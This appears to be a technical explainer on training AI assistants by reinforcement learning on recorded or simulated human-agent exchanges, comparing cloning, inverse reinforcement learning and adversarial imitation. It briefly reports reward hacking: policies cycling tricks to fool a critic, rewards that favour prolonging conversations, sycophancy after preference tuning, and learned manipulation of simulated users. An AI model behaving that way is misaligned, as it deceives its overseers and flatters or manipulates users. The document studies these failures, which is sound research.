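# Training AI Preferences by Reinforcement Learning on Recorded or Simulated Human-Agent Interactions

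## What it means to train an AI on records of people and agents

Developers can train an AI system on exchanges between an agent and the people it serves. An agent is a system that acts on behalf of a principal, which is a person or organisation and, in a chat, usually the user. The exchanges come from logs of real use, from people who play both parts, or from software that imitates a user. Many such agents are large language models, neural networks that first learn to predict text and then go through post-training, in which developers make them useful. Training on exchanges is part of post-training. It changes what the agent does and may also change what it tends to prefer, which is harder to check.

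### One exchange, and the words for it

In an invented exchange, a user writes, "Move my meeting with Dana to Thursday." The assistant asks, "Which week?" and the user replies, "This week. Obviously."

At each point the assistant faces a situation, here the conversation so far, and takes an action, here a reply. Its policy is the rule that connects the two. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), define a policy as a mapping from the history of an interaction to a probability distribution over the next action. So suppose that, after the request about Dana, the policy gives a probability of 0.5 to "Which week?", 0.3 to moving the meeting to this Thursday without asking, and 0.2 to everything else. (A language model really assigns probabilities to fragments of words, one after another, and the probability of a whole reply is their product.)

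The full sequence of situations and actions is a trajectory. In a chat two parties produce it, so its probability has two kinds of factor, which Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, write as

$$P(\text{trajectory}) = \prod_t P_{\text{user}}(u_{t+1} \mid c_t)\; P_{\text{assistant}}(a_{t+1} \mid c_t, u_{t+1})$$

where *c* is the conversation so far, *u* a user's message and *a* a reply. Training the assistant changes only the second factor. The first belongs to the user, whom Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, treat as the environment's "transition function": whatever determines the situation the assistant meets next. A patient user and an irritable one lead the same assistant into different conversations.

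A reward is a number that scores what happened. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as its first example, with a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials its policy shifts towards heating a cold room, because that brings more reward. Reinforcement learning is this loop of acting, scoring and adjusting. It aims to maximize the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less.

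Supervised learning treats a recorded answer as correct and raises its probability. Applied to the assistant's turn above, it raises the probability of "Which week?" from 0.5. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for what the policy did, not a correct answer. If the developer scores the user's irritation as −1, training lowers the probability of "Which week?" from 0.5 and shifts it to the alternatives, including guessing the week, which the assistant sometimes gets wrong. The same three messages can therefore move the policy in opposite directions, and the record doesn't determine which direction is right.

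### What a preference is in a trained model

A preference here means a stable tendency to choose some outcomes or actions over others. Suppose a developer penalises a model for asking ten thousand irritated users which week they mean, and the model stops asking. The model may have learned only something about calendars, or it may have learned a general tendency to act rather than ask, which would also show when a user asks it to delete a folder. Only the general tendency is a preference in this sense.

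In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use nearly this definition because it leaves aside whether AI systems are conscious. They gave 20 language models pairs of tasks and made each model start on the one it picked. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and they avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

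There is some evidence that such choices are orderly enough to be called preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that a single utility function, which ranks options and represents how strongly each is preferred, predicts a model's choices better as models get larger. Wang and colleagues found that cycles in preference grew rarer as models became more capable. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that one model's repeated choices may mix several different orderings, in which case an average ranking could describe none of them well.

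Experimenters can ask a model about matters its training left out to test whether training on examples shapes a tendency or only teaches the replies in the examples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built eleven training sets, varying one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100%. On reworded training questions, the models leaned further than the data did towards the group with the larger share. They leaned the same way, though less, on questions the training did not cover. Training sequences that ended in reinforcement learning exaggerated the imbalance least.

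In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models, each on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written from a single belief about the self. On a questionnaire unrelated to those events, covering how one copes, what one remembers and how one explains events, the models picked the reply that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable also answered "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer, about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. The questionnaire was multiple-choice, so it is weaker evidence about conduct than the "I don't know" result. Training on irritated exchanges about meetings could plausibly have side effects too.

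Models may also have preferences that no training objective obviously explains. Wang and colleagues call several of their findings emergent for this reason, including a dislike of real-estate tasks. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this because developers of leading models do not publish all their training data.

### Four things to do with the same record

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which means training the policy to predict the assistant's turn. The developer treats "Which week?" as a demonstration, an example of what the learner should do, and trains the policy to produce it. This assumes that the recorded assistant was worth copying, but the user in this case seems to disagree.

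The developer can also replay the user's side to a new assistant and see how it responds. This works well for the opening request but badly for the second message. A new assistant might move the meeting immediately, and then the user's "This week. Obviously." would answer a question the assistant never asked. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, using WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They kept the users' messages and had a different model write new versions of all the assistant's replies, using the surrounding conversation as a guide.

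The user's reaction can also serve as the reward. A crude version gives irritation a reward of −1. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer one, which shows the model the user's follow-up and computes how probable each word of the original reply would then have been. In the paper's example, a user wants a bare YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The extra words become less probable when the model is shown the complaint, and training then makes them less probable without the complaint too. In the meeting example, this method could penalise a question that was sensible when the assistant asked it, because the follow-up, "This week", contains the fact the assistant lacked and so makes asking which week look pointless.

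Finally, the developer can swap the roles and train a model to predict the user's messages. The resulting user simulator can produce new exchanges and respond to whatever a new assistant does, which avoids the mismatch between replayed user messages and the new assistant's replies. Many researchers skip this training and instruct an ordinary language model to play a user. Suh and colleagues note that these role-players are too cooperative and too well organised, and they leave out words like "obviously".

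### Where the interaction comes from, and where the reward comes from

These uses involve two decisions that are often conflated. One is where the interactions come from. Recorded exchanges are cheap and real, but an older policy produced them, and their situations may differ from those the new policy will meet (distribution shift). Live users supply on-policy data, meaning data from the version of the policy being trained, but this exposes real people to its mistakes. Simulated users supply on-policy data without that exposure, as long as they behave enough like people.

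The other decision is where the reward comes from. It can be based on how closely the new behaviour matches the record, on the person's reaction, or on the score a judge gives the conversation. The judge is usually another language model. If software can check whether the task's goal was met, the result of that check can be the reward. All of these are proxies for what the principal wants, and a policy can increase any of them in ways nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

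Naous and colleagues trained a small assistant against a simulated user, varying the user and the source of the reward separately. The simulated user was either a model instructed to play the role or a model fitted to WildChat users. With each, the reward was either a judge's rating of the reply or the simulated user's own rating. They then measured the share of items on task-specific checklists that the assistant satisfied, which was 28.8% before training.

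| Simulated user | Reward from a judge | Reward from the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed role-player | 39.8% | 40.5% |
| Fitted to real users | 41.1% | 41.4% |

All four combinations helped a great deal, and the gaps between them were under two points, with standard deviations of up to about one point across three rounds of sampling. They differed more clearly in computation, which more than doubled when a judge was used with the fitted simulator. This is partly because the judge has 14 billion parameters and the simulator has 4 billion, but a smaller judge produced almost no improvement.

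The source of the interactions mattered more when people judged the results. Suh and colleagues held the reward fixed, changed only the simulator, and had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. The assistant trained against a role-player beat the untrained one 51% of the time, about chance. The one trained against a simulator fitted to real users won 58% of the time.

### How this differs from paying raters

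The standard alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern at OpenAI. Forty contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers used about 13,000 prompts with such answers for supervised training. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers in a person's place. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the language model to score higher. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

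Training on comparisons makes sense because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write one, and, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out, asking users to write ideal answers is too expensive at scale. But in the meeting example, a rater with no calendar and no meeting to schedule sees the request and two candidate replies, "Which week?" and "Done, it's on this Thursday", and picks one. Lambert explains that in the usual set-up, one prompt and one answer make up the whole episode and the answer has no effect on the next prompt, so the irritated message never follows.

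Cost is the most obvious reason to look for alternatives to paid comparison data. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with the data delivered over six weeks. The comparisons should also involve outputs from the model in training or a close relative, so they become less useful as the model changes. Users produce text for free, and some of it contains feedback. Jin and colleagues count 26.5% of user messages in WildChat as renewed attempts at a request that include feedback on the last answer.

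Large conversation logs contain less explicit feedback than their size suggests. When Naous and colleagues had a language model label users' reactions in WildChat, 14% were critical, 1.3% were praise, and the rest were neutral. Neutral messages are hard to interpret, because a user who notices that an answer is incomplete may just rephrase the request without mentioning the problem. Criticism outnumbers praise by about eleven to one, so a reward built from explicit reactions mostly teaches a model what to avoid.

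Long interactions are also difficult for raters, who often judge only the last reply. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), two annotators agreed only moderately to substantially with a ranking that took later turns into account. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that people who compare single replies cannot foresee how the conversation will go.

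It also matters whose preferences the model learns. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. Lambert still lists as an open question whether choices people make at work, under instructions, carry over to users. Learning directly from users removes that gap, but approval is still not a safe target. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people consistently preferred models fine-tuned on preferences, but those models also scored half a point higher on a ten-point scale of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

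### Which case combines what

Six of the eight cases differ mainly in how they answer the two questions of source.

| Case | Source of the interaction | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Playhouse, DeepMind's virtual playroom | Recorded between people, then replayed | Match to the record |
| AssistanceZero, a building assistant in Minecraft | Simulated, with a learned model of the human | Progress on what the simulated person wants to build |
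| Recorded chats | Recorded | The user's next message, or a judge |
| Simulated users | Simulated | A judge, or the simulated user's rating |
| Cursor's coding agent Composer, and OpenAI's GPT-4o | Live | Users' reactions |
| Learned manipulation | Simulated | The simulated user's reaction |

The other two are about the choice of demonstrations. One proposes training an AI to defer, using examples of agents and their principals. The other is a set of experiments by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comparing demonstrations of good conduct with explanations of the reasons behind it.

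## Four ways to compute a reward from demonstrations

Recorded conversations don't contain scores, so researchers have to construct a reward before using them for reinforcement learning. They mostly reward correct predictions, give every demonstrated step the same reward, infer the reward the demonstrator seems to have been pursuing, or train a classifier to recognise the demonstrator. The choice affects the policy's preferences, even when the recordings are the same.

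Suppose that, in many recordings of the earlier request to move a meeting to Thursday, a human assistant asks which week the user means 80% of the time and guesses the other 20%. Behavioural cloning maximises the average log-probability of the recorded actions. If *p* is the policy's probability of asking, that average is 0.8 log *p* + 0.2 log(1 − *p*). It is highest at *p* = 0.8, so a cloned policy asks as often as the assistant did.

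### Rewarding correct predictions

Now let the policy choose an action itself, with a reward of 1 if the choice matches the recorded action *a\** and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward in situation *s* is just the probability of picking *a\**:

$$J = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\mathbb{1}[a = a^*] = \pi(a^* \mid s)$$

Training moves the network's parameters along the gradient ∇, the direction in which *J* rises fastest. Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π,

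$$\nabla J = \nabla \pi(a^* \mid s) = \pi(a^* \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid s)$$

Cloning follows ∇ log π(*a\** | *s*), without the factor π(*a\** | *s*) in front. For a single demonstration, the two gradients point the same way but differ in size. Under the exact-match reward, an action with probability 0.5 gets half the update that cloning would give it, and one with probability 0.01 gets one hundredth. *GFT* (2026) derives the same relation from the other direction, showing that cloning is reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward and an extra weight of 1/π, which cancels the factor. The weight lets cloning teach actions the policy would almost never try, but it also makes updates from improbable examples large and noisy.

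In practice, the policy also gets no reward until it samples the right action. If that action has probability 0.01, eight attempts include a match only about 8% of the time. GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the language-model results below, samples a group of attempts at the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and usually divides by its standard deviation. In a large group, this division changes the factor from π = 0.01 to √(π/(1 − π)), or about 0.1. A group with no match still provides no learning signal.

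The two methods also produce different final policies. Averaged over the meeting recordings, the match reward is 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which rises until *p* = 1. The policy therefore learns to ask every time, although the recorded assistant asked in only 80% of cases. If the assistant had a reason to guess in the other 20%, and the recorded situation doesn't reveal it, training on this reward still removes the guessing.

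Exact matching also penalizes paraphrases. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, gave partial credit. They cut an expert's solution into steps, showed the model the problem and the expert's earlier steps, let it reason freely, and compared its next step with the expert's. The reward is 2*M*/*T*, where *T* is the combined length of the two steps and *M* is the total length of the passages they share. Output in the wrong format gets −1, and the reasoning is not scored.

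By character overlap, "Which week do you mean?" scores 0.65 against a recorded "Which week?", while "Don't delete the folder" scores 0.85 against a recorded "Delete the folder". Overlap is a reasonable measure for algebra but a bad one wherever a single word reverses the meaning.

Algebra is where Deng and colleagues mostly used it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 hard mathematics problems, with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and averaged its scores on four competition-level benchmarks:

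| Training on the same problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Cloning the full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Cloning the final solutions | 16.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for a correct final answer | 24.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for similar steps | 27.6 |
| Similar steps, then correct final answers | 28.3 |

Cloning clearly hurt performance here, while the step reward improved it modestly. The improvement depended on discarding examples where all of the model's attempts earned nearly the same reward. Without that filter, the average was 24.7, the same as the untrained model's.

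### Reasoning before the prediction

Any text can serve as the record to predict. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) took 4,428 competition problems with their solutions and kept the positions where a small model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of one) was uncertain. A 14-billion-parameter model read the text up to such a position, wrote out its reasoning, and predicted the next token. The reward was 1 if the prediction matched the text and 0 otherwise.

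Before this training, the model was right on 1.4% of the hardest positions when it reasoned first, against 20.4% when it predicted directly. After training, its score with reasoning rose to 23.8%. Its score on separate mathematics questions with checkable answers also rose, from 51.2% to 56.3%, whereas ordinary next-token training on the same text lowered the same model's score to 10.7%. The gap is large, but the baseline is unusual because the model had already been trained to reason at length. Published solutions contain little of that reasoning, so copying them probably taught the model to stop. After further reinforcement learning on checkable questions, the model trained on next-token prediction still scored only 13.0%, against 58.3% for the model trained with the prediction reward.

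A smoother version doesn't sample a prediction at all. The model writes its reasoning *z*, and the developer then computes how probable the recorded answer has become. *GeneralThinker* (2026) gives the reward as

$$r = \log \pi(a^* \mid x, z) = \sum_t \log \pi(a^*_t \mid x, z, a^*_{<t})$$

where *x* is the prompt and the sum runs over the answer's tokens. The reasoning does not have to appear anywhere in the record. Reasoning that makes the recorded answer less surprising gets a higher reward. As *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, the gradient then has two parts:

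$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_z[r] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\, r\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid x, z)\,\big]$$

The first part is reinforcement learning on the reasoning. The second is plain cloning of the answer, at full strength.

Whether the reward is a probability or its logarithm matters a lot. If it is the raw probability, the model learns nothing from an answer whose probability starts near zero, which is the one-hundredth problem again. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly recommends logarithms for long recorded texts, because the product of many probabilities shrinks toward zero. In the meeting example, the raw probability also leads to a policy that always asks, while the logarithm leads back to 80%.

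*RLPR* (2025) instead averages the probabilities of the individual tokens. If a ten-token answer has nine tokens at 0.9 and one at 0.01, because the model expected a synonym, the geometric mean is 0.57 and the ordinary average is 0.81. One unexpected word therefore lowers the reward far less with the ordinary average.

### A constant reward for demonstrated steps

Prediction rewards deal with each recorded situation separately. They give the policy no guidance in situations the demonstrator never met, and a policy that makes mistakes will soon reach one. *SQIL* (soft Q imitation learning; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) offers a simple remedy. It stores the demonstrated steps in a memory with a reward of 1, then lets the learner act and stores all of its steps with a reward of 0. Each round of training draws half its steps from each source.

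The zeros look wrong, since they apply even when the learner does exactly what the demonstrator did. They work because of the underlying algorithm, Q-learning, which estimates the value of an action from its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\, V(s')$$

In the "soft" version, the policy picks actions with probability proportional to exp *Q*, and *V* is log Σ exp *Q* over the next actions. The mechanism is easier to see if we replace *V* with the value of the best next action and set γ to 0.9.

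1. Along the demonstrated path, each step earns 1 and leads to another demonstrated situation. If the path goes on indefinitely, its value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.
2. The learner strays by one step. Its own actions earn 0, but one that leads back to the path is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.
3. Two steps away, the first move back is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.
4. A move into a region from which the learner never returns is worth 0.

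The learner therefore takes the shortest route back, although nobody demonstrated how to return. It learns from the steps labelled 0 where each action leads.

Reddy and colleagues tested this in a car-racing game. All the demonstrations began with the car pointing along the track. When the learner also began that way, cloning and the constant reward did about the same, scoring 698 and 704. When the car started at 90 degrees to the track, the cloned policy drove straight into the grass and scored −45, while the policy trained with the constant reward scored 375, compared with the expert's 480.

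A second game, Lunar Lander, supports the explanation. From an unfamiliar starting position, agents trained by cloning landed 7% of the time, and agents trained with the constant reward landed 89% of the time. The constant reward's success rate fell to 12% without the learner's own steps in training, and to 41% with γ set to zero, which prevents values from spreading backwards from the demonstrations.

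A drawback of this method is that the learner's memory fills with good steps labelled 0 as the learner improves. The fitted value averages the two labels, so a step that is equally common in the demonstrations and the memory has an effective reward of ½. If the expert asks "Which week?" 80% of the time and the learner currently asks half the time, the effective reward, ignoring later steps, is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62 for asking and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29 for guessing. When training samples equally from the two sources, the reward for matching the expert doesn't fall below ½. Reddy and colleagues found that labelling good steps 0 did no harm if they stopped training once the error had levelled off.

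A bigger obstacle for an assistant is that old chat logs don't show how users would respond to its own actions, so this method needs live or simulated users.

Within a single reply, though, no user intervenes, so the next situation is just the text so far plus one more token. In this setting, cloning is closer to reinforcement learning than it looks. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, without discounting, token-by-token cloning optimises the same objective as a reduced form of inverse soft Q-learning, a relative of this method. The paper also recovers a reward for each token from the cloned model. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) likewise rewrites inverse soft Q-learning as cloning plus a term that ties the values of successive steps together.

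### Inferring the demonstrator's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning treats the recordings as evidence about what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) introduced the maximum-entropy form, in which the developer describes each trajectory τ by a list of features *f*(τ), such as the number of questions asked and the number of meetings scheduled in the wrong week. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, *R*(τ) = *w* · *f*(τ), with unknown weights *w*.

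Many distributions over trajectories would reproduce the average features of the demonstrations. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, so as to assume as little as possible beyond those averages. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out, this distribution has an exponential form:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}$$

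One extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The model therefore assigns higher probability to better behavior while allowing for demonstrators' mistakes. If chance affects what happens next, as when a user replies, the formula also multiplies the exponential of the reward by the probabilities of those chance events. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) gives the full formula.

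To fit the weights, maximise the log-probability of the demonstrations, which for one trajectory is *w* · *f*(τ) − log *Z*. The gradient of log *Z* is

$$\nabla_w \log Z = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{\tau} e^{R(\tau)} f(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_P[f]$$

and so, averaging over the demonstrations,

$$\nabla_w L = \bar{f}_{\text{demo}} - \mathbb{E}_{P}[f]$$

If the demonstrator does something more often than the model expects, its weight goes up. Let the meeting example have one feature, equal to 1 when the assistant asks. At *w* = 0 the model expects asking half the time, the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and *w* rises. It stops when e^*w* / (e^*w* + 1) = 0.8, at *w* = log 4 ≈ 1.39. (Adding the same constant to both rewards would fit equally well, one of several reasons why a fitted reward is not unique.)

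The inferred reward is 1.39 for asking and 0 for guessing, so a policy trained to maximise that reward alone always asks. To ask 80% of the time, as the demonstrator does, the policy must also get the entropy bonus that the model assumes the demonstrator gets.

The expected features are easy to calculate by hand when there are only two possible actions, but there are too many possible conversations to enumerate. Developers therefore alternate between two steps. They train a policy on the current reward and sample from it to estimate the expected features, then adjust the reward towards the demonstrations and away from the samples. Each adjustment may require a full run of reinforcement learning, which is why the classic versions take so much compute.

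The same alternation carries over to language models, with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, start from a policy that maximises a learned reward *r* but pays a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference model. The best such policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(*r*/β) and rescales them. If φ stands for the reward network's parameters, the gradient of the demonstrations' log-probability is then

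$$\nabla_\phi L = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\nabla_\phi r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\nabla_\phi r]\Big)$$

This is the difference of expected features again. Training raises the scores of the expert's answers and lowers the scores of the policy's.

### Learning to pass for the demonstrator

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) trained a classifier to tell demonstrated steps from the learner's, took one step of policy training to make the learner harder to detect, and repeated both updates. This avoided a full run of reinforcement learning for every reward.

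Write ρ_demo(*s*, *a*) for how often a situation and action occur together in the demonstrations, and ρ_policy(*s*, *a*) for how often they occur when the learner acts. Let *D* be the classifier's probability that a step came from the demonstrations, given equal numbers of both kinds. For each pair, the ideal classifier maximises

$$\rho_{\text{demo}} \log D + \rho_{\text{policy}} \log(1 - D)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ_demo / *D* = ρ_policy / (1 − *D*), and hence

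$$D = \frac{\rho_{\text{demo}}}{\rho_{\text{demo}} + \rho_{\text{policy}}}, \qquad r = \log\frac{D}{1-D} = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{demo}}}{\rho_{\text{policy}}}$$

If the learner asks "Which week?" half the time, the ideal classifier gives 0.62 for asking and 0.29 for guessing, the same fractions as the effective rewards in SQIL. The log-ratio reward is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for asking and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for guessing, so the learner asks more. If it overshoots to 90%, the rewards become −0.12 for asking and 0.69 for guessing, so it guesses more. At 80%, both rewards are zero and no longer push the learner toward either action.

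This works only if the developer keeps retraining the classifier as the learner changes. If the developer froze it after the first round, asking would still be worth 0.47 in every later round, and the learner would end up asking every time.

Because ρ counts situations as well as actions, the learner also has an incentive, absent in cloning, to stay in situations the demonstrator would have been in.

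The log-ratio comes from a successor, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) still uses it to train a small policy from a more expressive teacher. Ho and Ermon in effect used −log(1 − *D*), which in the example gives 0.96 for asking and 0.34 for guessing. Asking still scores higher, but the reward is positive at every step and zero once the episode ends, so the learner can gain by making episodes last. Reddy and colleagues noticed that this bias happened to help in Breakout and Space Invaders, where the aim is to stay alive. Applied to each turn of a chat, the same formula would favour keeping the user talking, whether or not the demonstrators did, simply because the reward is always positive.

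In tests on nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder ones. On the hardest, making a humanoid body walk, it matched the expert with every amount of data tried, while cloning never got above 60%. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task, where it needed fewer demonstrations. The classifier failed in the car-racing game, where it had to work from images, and GAIL scored −66 from the normal start, against cloning's 698. DeepMind's Playhouse, the first of the cases, used adversarial imitation on recordings of people.

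With text, a classifier that sees one answer at a time ends up guessing as the policy improves, and its guesses add noise to the reward. Cai and colleagues therefore showed their critic the expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question and had it either pick the expert's or declare a tie. The policy gets a reward of 1 if the critic picks the wrong answer and 0.6 for a tie. On the mathematical tasks, the critic gets 1 for picking correctly and 0.55 for a tie, slightly more than the 0.5 it would average by guessing. In one run, it eventually declared a tie about 70% of the time.

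The policy and the critic are the same language model with different instructions, and both reason before they answer. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar game to train a small chat model on a larger one's replies. Its reward model is a separate discriminator that changes along with the small model.

These games are prone to reward hacking. When the critic trained only on recent answers, the policy learned to cycle through a set of tricks, returning to each once the critic could no longer detect it. Cai and colleagues countered this by drawing half the critic's training examples from a store of all past answers. Removing the store lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from 41.3% to 35.4%. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the same method to chat models.

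Even a critic that resists tricks can reward very different answers at different points in training, and its written justifications don't provide a usable list of criteria. A developer therefore can't tell which preferences the demonstrations have instilled just by examining the critic.

### When the extra work beats cloning

Cai and colleagues also ran the most useful comparison, trying several of these rewards on the same demonstrations. Their tasks included Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. For DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, the demonstrations were final answers without workings. For poetry, they were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than the original.

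| Training | Countdown, % correct (1.5B parameters) | DeepMath, % correct (7B) | Poetry, % judged better than the original (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Cloning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Cloning with added explanations | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| Adversarial reward | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reward from an answer checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | not available |

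The adversarial reward beats cloning on all three tasks, by 14 to 19 points. The likelihood reward beats cloning only on DeepMath. On Countdown, the untrained model almost never solves the puzzle, and Cai and colleagues suspect that its probabilities for the right answer carried too little information to learn from. The poetry result may be partly due to an implementation choice. One of their two versions of the likelihood reward gives the same minimum score to every answer with a log-probability below −10, and almost any whole poem falls below that. Only the other version, which uses the average log-probability per token, could then have taught the model anything about poems.

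*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) hypothesises that reinforcement learning extracts more from the same data because recognising a good answer is often simpler than producing one. A modest set of demonstrations may then be enough to train a model to judge answers but not to produce good ones, and reinforcement learning uses those judgements to search for good answers. Countdown fits this hypothesis well because its sums are easy to check. DeepMath fits less well because checking an answer often means solving the problem. Even so, the adversarial reward's lead on DeepMath over the best method without a checker grew with model size, from 3.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 8.2 at 7 billion.

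A simpler explanation fits both. The demonstrations were answers without reasoning, so cloning taught the model to answer immediately. The cloned model scored 40.7% on Countdown with a limit of either 256 or 4,096 tokens. The adversarially trained model scored lower at 256 tokens (33.1%), matched the cloned model at 512, and reached 61.3% at 4,096. Much of its advantage seems to come from letting the model work out its own reasoning, since the demonstrations included none.

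Reinforcement learning is most likely to beat cloning when the learner will meet situations outside the recordings, as in the turned car, or when the recordings show results but not how the demonstrator reached them. It is also likely to do better when the demonstrations are few, long and difficult, as in the step-similarity experiment. Cloning does about as well when the situations are familiar and the decisions short. Some comparisons also overstate the advantage of reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter coding model trained with their step reward fixed 14.8% of a set of real software faults when told which files to edit, compared with 8.4% for a cloned model of the same size. But the cloned model dates from 2024, and theirs learned from 5,000 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, so the data differed as well as the method.

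Part of the benefit may not need a reward. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents try alternatives to the expert's action and trained them to predict what happened next, such as the error message after entering an invalid date on a booking site. In a second version, the agents learned from written explanations of why the expert's action was better. Both versions beat plain imitation in eight environments and could match or exceed it with half the expert data or less. Reinforcement learning also gave better results when it started from these agents than from agents trained by imitation.

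All of these methods take more computation than cloning. Cai and colleagues used 8 H100 processors for cloning and 16 or 32 for reinforcement learning, depending on model size. Each training step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath with the critic than with an answer checker. Training also took more steps, because the critic had to learn its task first. Ho and Ermon needed about as much interaction with the simulator as they had needed to train their experts on the true reward.

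The prediction reward of Dong and colleagues takes the most compute. Ordinary next-token training learns from every position in a text in one pass. With their method, the model generated eight separate chains of reasoning for each position it trained on, or about two million chains over 1,000 training steps.

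## Known ways that learning from demonstrations fails

Much of that extra computation goes into letting the learner act for itself during training. Cloning skips this step, so small errors can compound. Other failures happen because the recordings leave things out, and some of these persist no matter how much data the developer collects.

### Small errors that compound

Suppose a cloned assistant has a task of *T* = 100 steps and takes a wrong action with probability ε = 0.01 in any situation the demonstrator would have reached. One expected error in 100 steps sounds harmless. But the first error may put the assistant somewhere no demonstrator ever was, say with a meeting in the wrong Dana's calendar, and its training doesn't cover what to do there. If it gets everything wrong from then on, the expected number of errors is

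$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37$$

because 1 − 0.99^*t* is the probability that the first error has happened by step *t*.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a general bound that Ross and Bagnell proved. If the penalty for each step is at most 1, the clone's total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most ε*T*². Roughly, the clone can be expected to make ε*T* errors, and each can spoil up to *T* later steps. With the numbers above, the bound is 100, which is the largest possible total penalty for 100 steps, so it guarantees nothing. On some problems the extra penalty does grow with *T*², so the bound isn't merely loose.

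The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

The extra cost is then at most about *u*ε*T*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the demonstrator takes over right afterwards. If the demonstrator can always recover with one extra step, *u* is 1 and the bound is 0.01 × 100 = 1. If the mistake is permanent, like a deleted folder, *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound is back at 100.

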